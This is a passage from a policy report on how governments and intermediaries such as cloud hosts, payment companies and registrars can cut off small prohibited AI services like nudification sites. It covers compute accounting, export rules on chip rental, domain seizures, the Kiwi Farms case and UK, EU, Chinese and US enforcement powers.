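A hosting company cannot afford an intelligence report on a customer who pays €10 a month. For small customers, a realistic check would be to ask for an identity document and a payment card. The operator of a prohibited service can get both from someone else, much as sellers rent payment accounts in other people's names. The check would still make it more expensive for an operator to return after an account is closed, and it would give investigators a name to start from.

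### Measuring how much computing a customer uses

Compute accounting, as Heim and colleagues call it, estimates how many calculations a customer has run. The simplest version uses the bill:

calculations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time in use × share of top speed actually reached

The company knows the first three factors exactly and has to assume a value for the last. The result is an upper limit for any single task, because the customer may have divided the chips among several. The company can get a better estimate by reading counters built into the chips, or by measuring the flow of data to their memory and the power they draw.

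In 2023 the US government set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations (100 trillion trillion) for training runs. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of their top speed. At the same rate, a small image service with four of these chips would take about 3,700 years to reach the threshold.

A large developer might try to stay under a computing limit by dividing its work among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if the limit is set just above what current models need. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten companies with enough chips and coordinate the work across them. They recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total, since one company might see only part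 of a training run.

### Telling a training run from a small service

Workload classification means working out what kind of computing a customer is doing without reading its code. A company could begin with the chips that the customer ordered, then look at how the machines behave. It could also ask customers to declare what they are doing and investigate when the signals don't match. The main differences between training a large model and running a small service are these:

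| Signal | Large training run | Small service that answers users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Tens of thousands in 2024 | Possibly one |
| How busy the chips are | Fairly constant | Rises and falls with the number of users |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular patterns | Little or none |
| Traffic with the internet | Little during the run | Requests in and answers out, all day |
| Changes to the model in memory | Continuous | None |

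Heim and colleagues cite a promising laboratory study that used records of more than 3,000 tasks on AI chips to tell ten types of model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers ran most of the tasks in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of machine and with fairly standard software. Real customers' tasks vary much more, and some customers would disguise theirs. Disguise usually wastes computing power, which is a serious drawback for someone spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run but matters little to someone with one chip.

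A 5 percent error rate also means that most flags will be wrong when banned activity is rare. Suppose that a cloud company runs 10,000 tasks, ten of them for banned services, and that its software catches nearly all of the ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Staff would have to examine about 500 lawful tasks to find at most ten unlawful ones. Heim and colleagues warn that 5 percent may be too high even for large training runs, because of the possible consequences of mistakenly reporting a customer to a regulator.

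For a small service, the signals can show that a customer is probably running a model for the public, but not what the model produces. A lawful app that restores old family photographs and a nudification service could use the same chips in the same pattern. Cloud companies don't have even a rough guide like the merchant category code.

Heim and colleagues describe a possible technical answer, confidential computing. Some modern chips have a sealed area where a program can run without the cloud company seeing it, and can produce a trustworthy record of what ran there. A customer could use this to prove, for example, that its model had passed a safety test, while keeping the model secret. As of 2024, developers had not fully tested these methods in commercial use. A dishonest customer would not volunteer the proof, so a law would have to require it from everyone who rents chips, including the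 many small, honest customers.

Outside information is an easier way to find small services. A web host's staff can see what a publicly advertised nudification site does by visiting it, and a complaint with a link would let them check it in a few minutes. Ordinary hosts and chip renters are therefore better suited to a duty to act on orders or well-founded complaints than to a general duty to find banned services themselves. Customer declarations could also help, since a false one would give the company a simple reason to close the account.

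### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and the foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. According to Heim and colleagues, the companies would also have to identify each customer's ultimate owners and report foreign customers who trained very large models. The government could tell them to restrict an account, or a whole country's access, if there was a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking.

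The proposal was broader than the scheme Heim and colleagues favoured because its identity checks covered all foreign customers, not only the largest, but it left out customers in the United States. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had criticised the idea in 2023 as ineffective against hackers, intrusive and bad for American cloud companies' competitiveness.

But this breadth helps in enforcing a ban on a small AI service. The operator of a nudification site in Minsk would fall far below any threshold based on computing power, but would have to give a name to rent even one server from an American company. The checks might deter some operators and would help investigators with others. An operator could avoid the checks by renting from a company outside the American system.

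The proposal drew on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction that the reports on large training runs were based on. The American measures of 2026 use export controls instead.

### Bills and a new rule on renting chips abroad

American law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years it generally let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. Cloud companies had worked for nearly two decades on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere built businesses renting chips to customers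 who could not lawfully buy them.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the main US export-control statute to cover remote use of American technology when officials judge that the use could seriously harm national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). It would apply to a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, and officials would decide which items, countries and users to restrict. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026)).

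An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate, and the new one had not passed there by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

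A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, has been before the House since June 2026. It would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released an interim rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

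The department had no new power over cloud services, so it attached the condition to the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The condition continues after delivery, so a data centre that starts renting its existing chips to such a company must get permission first. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

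Suppliers cannot safely rely on ignorance as a defence. They must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers an intermediate customer that rents chips to train or supply models for a company in a restricted country, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The FTC takes a similar approach to payment processors that skip the card networks' checks.

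The rule works much like the card networks' contracts, which let Visa put pressure on a bank in Mauritius. American officials have no direct authority over most data centres in Malaysia, but the operators of those data centres want American chips. Few other governments could copy this, because few control a product that cloud companies everywhere need. Such restrictions can also begin before a law requires them. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, said in November that it would stop selling to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

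The rule does not cover small services, because it applies only above a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Belarus is among the restricted countries, but a company based in Minsk that rented ten such chips would use just over 1 percent of the limit. A government could set a lower threshold for a particular banned service, but it would then have to name the service, because nobody could find it by the amount of computing it used.

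### What happened when police seized attack services' addresses

Laws on cloud customers are too new for anyone to know whether they work, but researchers have measured what happened when infrastructure companies stopped supporting particular websites. PayPal tried to cut off attack services in 2014 and 2015. Police in several countries later targeted these services, working with companies including Cloudflare and the registrar Namecheap, which sells web addresses, to redirect the services' addresses to a police warning page.

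The first wave of seizures came on 14 December 2022 and the second on 5 May 2023. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police to monitor and rank the services, recorded which ones returned:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services hit | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
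| Seized addresses registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Seized addresses registered through Namecheap | 82% | 54% |

The first wave hit 48 services, about half of those then operating, and 23 of them never came back. Two of the 23 openly gave up and advertised their addresses or source code for sale, while the rest left quietly. The other 25 returned quickly, usually at an address very like the old one, and announced it to customers on Telegram. Some operators already had spare addresses.

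By the second wave, fewer services used registrars in the United States. The numbers are small, but the shift fits the pattern in payments, where sellers moved to suppliers that were harder to reach. The median time between registering a new address and having a working site also fell, from eight hours to two.

Services that returned at new web addresses got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than they had at their old ones. A new address costs a few dollars, so the damage came from customers who did not find it or no longer trusted the service. This suggests that losing an address can hurt a small seller much more than the price of a replacement implies.

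The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, however. To measure it, Vu and colleagues compared records from two networks of decoy servers, from the security company Netscout, and from the services' own websites. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the seizures from seasonal changes and longer trends. The last column here converts the model's results into percentages:

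| Source of weekly attack counts | Before | After | Fall | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, the attack type most typical of these services | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Services' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

All four falls are statistically significant, but the model may still overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing. The second wave had no significant effect on the number of attacks in any of the four sources.

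Visitor numbers fell but attacks recovered, which suggests that customers moved to other services. About a quarter of the visitors to seized addresses went to more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. Two services that together reported over half of all attacks survived both waves, and new small services appeared. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting supply may not be enough while demand continues.

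The seizures also came with other measures, so their own effect is hard to isolate. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator. British police had also paid for search adverts saying that such attacks are illegal, and set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered. Users of a popular hacking forum expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier. Some of the operators who left may have feared prison more than losing a web address, and an offshore operator who feels safe from arrest might not react the same way.

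### What happened when companies abandoned Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an online forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender people, feminists and disabled people. Some targets have killed themselves. Its case is a test of whether private companies can remove a website without police or a court order. It involved more kinds of infrastructure company than the seizures of attack services did.

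Mastercard, Visa and PayPal had already stopped serving the forum in 2016, hundreds of companies that rent out small servers had dropped it between 2014 and 2019, and a registrar had ended its contract in 2021. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that none of this affected the forum's overall activity. Its members came to talk to each other, so unlike a shop, it could continue without card payments. A free AI service run by a hobbyist might be equally hard to stop through banks.

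In August 2022 a member of the forum made a false emergency call that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist, who then began a public campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Opponents could easily knock the site offline if it had no delivery network to absorb attacks. Cloudflare at first published a policy defending its neutrality and saying that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. Three days later, on 3 September, it stopped serving the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life and a legal process that was too slow.

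After the withdrawal, the forum moved to an address protected by DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, and its activity fell by only about 20 percent. DDoS-Guard dropped it two days later. Another protection company, DiamWall, stopped protecting it on 15 September, and at least four of the world's 15 or so largest network operators later refused to carry the forum's traffic.

All this took the forum completely offline for about two weeks, from 19 to 26 September and from 23 to 29 October. Its owner found other network routes and set up a separate hosting company to run it. By the end of December, posts, active users and visits were at about half their earlier level. About 87 percent of casual users had left, but half of the core members remained.

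Members moved between addresses and to Telegram while the forum was down, then mostly returned when it came back. The publicity also attracted people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and visits briefly doubled. Many new members joined, and they became more abusive in their first few weeks, by the researchers' automated measure.

Activity did not change significantly at Lolcow Farm, a rival forum. This makes it less likely that a general decline in such forums caused the fall at Kiwi Farms, and it suggests that few Kiwi Farms members moved to Lolcow Farm. The researchers followed Kiwi Farms for only two months after its second recovery, so they could not tell whether activity there would stay low.

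The forum outlasted the campaign against it. Messages under the campaign's hashtag fell from nearly 900 a day to under 100 within a few weeks, and to almost none soon after. A public authority might have kept up the pressure longer.

Vu and colleagues also think that a series of court orders against individual suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless authorities can arrest, restrain or deter the people who run the site. Their evidence is indirect, because no court was involved in the Kiwi Farms case. Orders could have bound several companies at once and prevented them from returning as suppliers, but they could not have bound a host that the forum's owner controlled in a country where the forum was legal.

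An operator like that needs skill and persistence. The owner of the forum Kiwi Farms kept the software and a full copy of the content, and spent months repairing the system. Many small AI services depend on an open-weight model that anyone can download, so their operators have even less to rebuild. But their customers may be less loyal than the forum's core members. If they behave like its casual users, interruptions of a few weeks could drive most of them away.

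### Sanctions on hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, which appeals to operators whom other companies have refused. Governments have begun to impose financial sanctions on these hosts. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the LockBit ransomware group. The US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, that July.

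By November, according to the Treasury, Aeza was moving its systems to other companies to hide its involvement. The Treasury responded by sanctioning Hypercore, a British-registered company that it said Aeza was using as a front. Aeza had found a way to continue in under five months, so authorities have to keep tracing the new companies, just as brand owners had to follow counterfeiters from bank to bank.

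Sanctions on a host also put pressure on its suppliers, such as its banks and the networks that connect it to the internet. Because they affect all of the host's customers, including any lawful ones, they are a drastic way to stop one AI website. They are easier to justify against a company that mainly serves criminals than against an ordinary host that was slow to answer a complaint.

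## Laws that already allow orders against intermediaries of online and AI services

Several governments already have laws that allow orders to stop supplying one named service, or something close to it. Such orders are narrower than sanctions on a whole host. Britain's law is the most detailed and lists payment companies among its examples of who must comply, but Ofcom has never asked a court for an order under it.

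### Britain: which AI services the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on three kinds of service: services where users can see each other's content, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. For example, a social network must look for and remove illegal content, and a pornography site must keep children out. The Act does not ban any kind of service. Ofcom can ask for an order against an intermediary only if the provider has broken a duty, so it cannot use these orders against a service that has no duties, however harmful the service is.

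Many AI chatbots fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases to answer, and it does not generate pornography. A chatbot that helped people commit fraud could meet all three conditions. Ofcom would then have no grounds for an order against the company that collected the chatbot's subscription payments.

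The Online Safety Act usually covers nudification sites because they generate pornography, but the duty it places on pornography sites is to check that visitors are adults. Itai Tech, the nudification company that paid Ofcom £55,000, had failed to do this. A nudification site that checked ages properly and did not let users share images with each other might comply with the Act even if it generated nude images of thousands of people without their consent.

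The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 describes a power for the Technology Secretary to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act, with duties to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit certain serious crimes. In March 2026 the House of Lords had voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, but the government preferred to extend the existing regulation. Any orders against a chatbot's intermediaries will therefore depend on the regulations made under this power.

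### What a British court can order

Under the Online Safety Act, a court can make two kinds of order. A service restriction order applies to suppliers, and can cover any company that directly or indirectly helps to provide the service, or that displays or promotes its content. The Act's examples are search engines, social networks, advertising technology companies and companies that transfer money. The Act does not list cloud companies as an example, but its definition seems wide enough to include web hosts, companies that rent out chips, and companies that run the AI model behind someone else's website.

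An access restriction order applies to companies that can stop people in Britain from reaching the service, such as internet providers and app stores. Ofcom can ask for one only if an order against suppliers has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm. Parliament thus treated blocking a website as a more serious step than cutting off its money and advertising.

Both kinds of order can name companies outside Britain and require a company to end an existing contract. But they must affect only British users as far as possible. This is hard to do with payments, because an acquiring bank that closes a seller's account stops the seller's sales in every country. A court would probably prefer to order British issuing banks to decline payments to the seller, or the acquiring bank to refuse British cards.

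The order must identify the provider and each company that has to act, and must set a deadline and an expiry date. A payment processor not named in the order has no duty under it. If an AI service lost one processor and signed up with another, Ofcom would presumably have to return to court, much as brand owners had to complain again each time a counterfeiter changed banks.

### What Ofcom has to prove

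To get a service restriction order, Ofcom must satisfy the court that the provider has broken a duty and is still breaking it. It must also show one of the following:

- the provider has not taken the steps that Ofcom required in its final decision;
- the provider has not paid its fine, in a case where the decision required no such steps;
- the provider would probably ignore a decision if Ofcom made one;
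- the circumstances or the risk of harm justify going to court without waiting for the usual procedure to finish.

The court must then be satisfied that the intermediary supplies the service, and that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. It must also consider the rights of the provider, the intermediary and the service's British users. For an access restriction order, the harm must be significant.

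Ofcom can seek an interim order earlier, and needs to show only that the provider is probably breaking a duty, that a full application would have good prospects on a first look, and that the likely harm is too serious to wait. The interim order lasts until its expiry date or until the court decides on the full application. A court can make any of these orders without telling the provider or the intermediaries beforehand, if it thinks this appropriate.

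These rules would let Ofcom act against a dangerous AI service well before it had finished investigating. But no court has yet decided how much evidence would be enough, and a judge may hesitate to make a bank end a contract over a probable breach. Ofcom also has to gather evidence that each intermediary does business with the AI service, which for a bank would probably mean making a test purchase.

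### The suicide forum

Ofcom came closest to using these powers in a case about an online suicide forum run from the United States. It opened the investigation on 9 April 2025, less than a month after the first duties took effect, and has chosen not to name the forum. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records the later steps in the case.

On 1 July 2025 the forum began to block visitors with British internet addresses. Its landing page promoted ways round the block until Ofcom intervened. In November the Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline, gave Ofcom evidence that people in Britain could still use the forum through a copy at another address. Ofcom checked and found the copy had been reachable until at least 6 November.

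Ofcom issued its final decision on 13 May 2026, thirteen months after opening the case. It fined the provider £950,000 and gave it until 28 May to comply with its duties. The forum's registered British users could still log in without a VPN, so Ofcom considered the breach ongoing. Ofcom said it was preparing a court application in case the provider did not comply, but it never made the application.

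By July the forum had closed the remaining route for nearly all registered users. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), published on 20 July, concluded that the legal grounds for an order no longer existed. The provider could do nothing more to keep out British users without affecting people in other countries, whom the Act does not protect. The fine was still unpaid, but an unpaid fine does not justify an order without a continuing breach. Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order that would take effect if the forum lifted its block, but found that the Act did not allow one.

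The threat of a court order worked in the sense that a provider with no British assets shut out most British users. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, since the forum had begun blocking British visitors ten months before Ofcom announced that it was preparing an order. Anyone with a VPN can still get in, as can a very small number of existing members for technical reasons. LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum* reported that the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that links the forum to 164 British deaths, called Ofcom's decision "incomprehensible".

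Major search engines removed links to the forum after the investigation, without an order. Ofcom wrote to internet providers to confirm that they can include suicide material in their content filters under its guidance on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike. These filters work only for households that have them switched on, but they can cover copies of the site as soon as someone finds those copies.

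The provider of a prohibited AI service could likewise ignore Ofcom for a year, block British visitors when an order became likely, and lift the block once attention had moved elsewhere. Ofcom would then have to prove a new continuing breach, although the urgent grounds would let it skip some steps.

Ofcom and the government are now reviewing the powers. By October 2026, Ofcom had opened 40 investigations covering more than 100 services and was looking for ways to use its disruption powers more easily, according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* (2026). That month, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator would not give up when it reached the limits of the Act, and might ask for more powers (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). By early December, Ofcom had not announced an application against any service.

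### Britain's crime of supplying nudification tools

Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. "Tool" includes software, data and online services. A court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant supplied the tool for this purpose, so a provider cannot avoid liability by calling its site a photo editor. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images of anyone without their consent. The provider of a general image generator with good safeguards should therefore avoid conviction.

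The offence covers acts abroad only if the person responsible is a UK national or the company is British. Prosecutors could argue that a man in Minsk who sells fake nudes to a customer in London commits the crime in England, but the police would still have to arrest him.

The Act does more about web hosts. A host does not commit the offence by storing a customer's nudification tool if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly after finding out. A host that knows and does nothing loses this protection. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the host had supplied the tool, but a well-documented complaint would give it a strong reason to remove it. Companies that only carry internet traffic have a wider exemption.

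The offence does not mention payment companies, but an older British money laundering law, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, may still affect them. Once supplying a nudification tool is a crime, the money earned from it is the proceeds of crime. The Act also covers money earned abroad if the conduct would have been a crime in the UK. It makes an exception for conduct that was lawful where it happened, but not for offences that carry more than a year in prison in Britain. A British payment company that suspected one of its sellers of running a nudification site would therefore have to report it to the National Crime Agency, and would normally need the agency's consent before moving the money.

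This reporting duty is probably more useful against British companies that collect money for foreign sites than against the customer's own bank. A customer's €10 becomes the proceeds of crime only when the seller receives it. The duty also depends on suspicion, and a payment company that sees a short seller name and a code for software may not suspect anything.

A separate offence covers tools for making sexual images of children, and possessing one is enough to commit it. The offence was not yet in force when the Act passed.

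### The European Union

The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that, for example:

- manipulate people in ways that cause them significant harm;
- score people on their social behaviour, with unjustified consequences;
- predict from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime;
- build facial-recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet;
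- infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on nudification tools and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material was added to this list on 2 December 2026. A provider that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The power over intermediaries comes from the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, which the AI Act applies to AI systems. AI therefore has national authorities like those that look for dangerous toys and electrical goods. If a product presents a serious risk and nothing else would be effective, the authority can require that content about the product be removed from a website or app, or that a warning be shown there. If that does not happen, it can require online service providers to restrict access to the website or app, and can ask other relevant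 companies to help.

To block a nudification site, an authority would thus have to establish a serious risk, meaning one severe or likely enough to need rapid intervention. It would also have to demand removal first and rule out gentler measures. Unless the matter is urgent, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. On that timetable, an authority that opened a case on the day the nudification ban began could not order anything before mid-December.

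The authority can order companies to restrict access to a website or an app. Web hosts, internet providers and app stores can do this, but the power does not fit banks and card networks well, because refusing a payment does not restrict access. The 2019 regulation sets only the minimum powers that authorities must have, so a member state could add payment blocking to its own law. In the Norwegian gambling case, the EFTA Surveillance Authority reasoned that a bank may refuse a payment that national law prohibits, which suggests that European payment law would not prevent this.

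The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, offers a second route. National authorities and courts can order a host or platform to act against a specific piece of illegal content. The power to make such an order must come from other law, but the Act standardises what the order contains: the legal basis, the reasons, the exact location of the content and the countries covered. The provider must then report what it did. These rules do not cover payment companies either.

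Anyone can also report illegal content to a host, which has to consider the report and decide whether to remove the content. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner used this procedure against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot company, by reporting its app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The commissioner had asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from German app stores or stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China, and DeepSeek had done neither. Apple and Google had to review the app but did not have to remove it.

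Chatbots are also coming under the Digital Services Act directly. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so from January 2027 it must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. A court in a member state can temporarily cut off access to a service that persistently breaks the Digital Services Act, but only if the breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety. Courts would probably reserve this for extreme cases. Under the AI Act, at least, a small offshore nudification site is a much easier target than ChatGPT.

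### China

China regulates foreign AI services through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to any service that generates text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the government. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not ban any kind of AI by name, but a foreign service that does not meet these conditions is unlawful.

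Under Article 20, if a service from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, notifies "relevant bodies" to take technical and other necessary measures against it. The article does not list these bodies. Telecoms companies are the obvious candidates, since they already block foreign websites, and the wording seems broad enough to cover app stores, cloud companies and payment companies too.

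Under Article 20, the regulator needs no court order and has no set standard of proof to meet. It does not have to hear the provider first, keep the measures proportionate, or give them an end date. Nor does it have to consider the rights of lawful users, as a British court would before making an order. The power is therefore much quicker to use than a British court order, and much easier to abuse.

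It is hard to tell how often the regulator has used Article 20, because the measures do not require it to publish its notices. The best-known actions came before the measures took effect. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, which run the country's main payment apps as well as many other services, not to offer access to ChatGPT. About two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that their apps included content illegal in China. Both cases suggest that informal instructions and companies' caution already accounted for much of the blocking of AI services.

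American companies' own policies also make the effect of the Chinese rules hard to measure. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been connecting to its models anyway. A user in China who cannot reach ChatGPT may therefore be blocked by OpenAI or under the Chinese rules.

### American federal law

The main American federal law on fake nudes is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act does not ban the tools used to make such images.

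Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim, or someone acting for the victim, must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. No court or agency has to approve the request. The FTC can seek penalties from a platform that fails to comply.

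The Act places no duties on payment companies or cloud companies, and it expressly excludes internet access providers and email services. A nudification site may also escape the removal duty if it sends each image only to the customer who ordered it, because there may be no published copy to remove until the customer posts it somewhere else.

Federal officials can seize domain names with a judge's warrant, restrict large-scale chip rental through export controls, and pursue payment processors that help defraud consumers. None of these gives an agency a general power to order a bank or cloud company to drop a named AI service.

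### California's laws on suppliers

California has gone further than Congress. Under Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, people shown in fake sexual images can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps to make or distribute the images. The attorney general and certain local government lawyers can also sue, for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

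The law has a special rule for companies that supply a "deepfake pornography service", a website or app whose main purpose is to create such images. Once a supplier receives evidence that the service is breaking the law, it has 30 days to stop supplying it. If it continues, the court will presume that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. The rule can apply to suppliers in any industry, including payment processors, web hosts, companies that rent out chips, and content delivery networks.

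This is a form of liability for helping, but the notice makes it work somewhat like an order. Somebody else must bring the evidence to the bank, so the bank does not have to find nudification sites or guess which are illegal. Since the law covers only services whose main purpose is making these images, a bank also has little reason to drop every image generator. But no judge has examined the evidence when the 30 days begin, and a processor that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a small site would probably close the account without checking the complaint.

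The law could matter for a company like ClothOff, whose operators are out of reach but whose suppliers may have offices in San Francisco. It would not affect a processor with no American business. It is difficult to know how often lawyers have used the 30-day notice, because they can send one privately and the supplier can comply without a lawsuit. Minnesota's law against nudification tools, by contrast, targets the companies that offer them.

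California's Assembly Bill 831, a gambling law from the same year, is stricter. It banned sweepstakes casinos from January 2026 and made it a crime to knowingly and willfully support one. Sweepstakes casinos are websites that sell customers virtual coins for casino games and add a second currency that can be exchanged for cash prizes, which their operators said made them lawful promotions. The law names financial institutions, payment processors, companies that check customers' locations, makers of casino games, platform providers and the marketers who send the casinos customers. The penalty is a fine of $1,000 to $25,000, up to a year in jail, or both. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

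This law doesn't give a supplier notice or 30 days to comply, so prosecutors have to prove what the supplier knew. That requirement protects an ordinary bank whose customer lied about its business, but it also gives a less scrupulous bank a reason not to ask questions.

Some suppliers left before the governor signed the ban in October 2025. In August, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the sweepstakes casino Stake.us and several companies that made its games. Within weeks one of them, Pragmatic Play, announced it would stop supplying American sweepstakes casinos. The lawsuit is therefore a likelier cause of its departure than the new law, although the bill was already before the legislature and may have contributed.

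A ban on an AI service could copy the list of suppliers, replacing game makers with the companies that supply AI models. But the large game makers hold gambling licences in many places and could lose them if they were caught supplying illegal casinos. A nudification site built on an open-weight model has no such supplier. For that site, the ban would cover only payment, hosting and marketing companies, some of which would have much less to lose than a licensed game maker.

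### Powers and uses compared

| Law | Who decides | Payment companies | Cloud and hosting companies | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK service restriction order | A court, at Ofcom's request | Yes, among the Act's examples | Probably | No application announced |
| UK access restriction order | A court, at Ofcom's request | No | Possibly; mainly for internet providers and app stores | No application announced |
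| Nudification offence, England and Wales | Prosecutors and a criminal court | Not mentioned, but money-laundering duties may apply | Yes, if a host knows and does not remove the tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU product-checking powers under the AI Act | National authority | No | Yes, to restrict access | Nudification ban in force since 2 December 2026 |
| China's Article 20 | Internet regulator | Probably | Yes | No duty to publish notices; known cases came before it took effect |
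| US Take It Down Act | Victim's request, enforced by the FTC | No | No, unless the company runs a platform for users' content | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |
| California's deepfake law | Victim or public lawyer gives notice; a court decides later | Yes, after 30 days | Yes, after 30 days | Notices can be private |
| California's sweepstakes-casino law | Prosecutors and a criminal court | Yes, if they knowingly help | Yes, if they knowingly help | At least one game supplier left before the ban |

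## Nudification services as the first test on AI

Most laws covering suppliers to AI services are too new to have an enforcement record. There is already evidence about nudification services, because American officials, an Australian regulator and several campaign groups have put pressure on them and their suppliers since 2024. That pressure came far more through lawsuits, letters and published investigations than through binding orders, so the evidence mostly shows what payment companies, app stores and hosts do when they have a choice.

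### The sites and their suppliers

A nudification site usually gives each visitor a few free images, often blurred or watermarked, and then sells credits or a subscription. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 popular sites in July 2024 without uploading any photos. At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost 31 cents on average. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women, and only ten mentioned that the user needed the consent of the person pictured.

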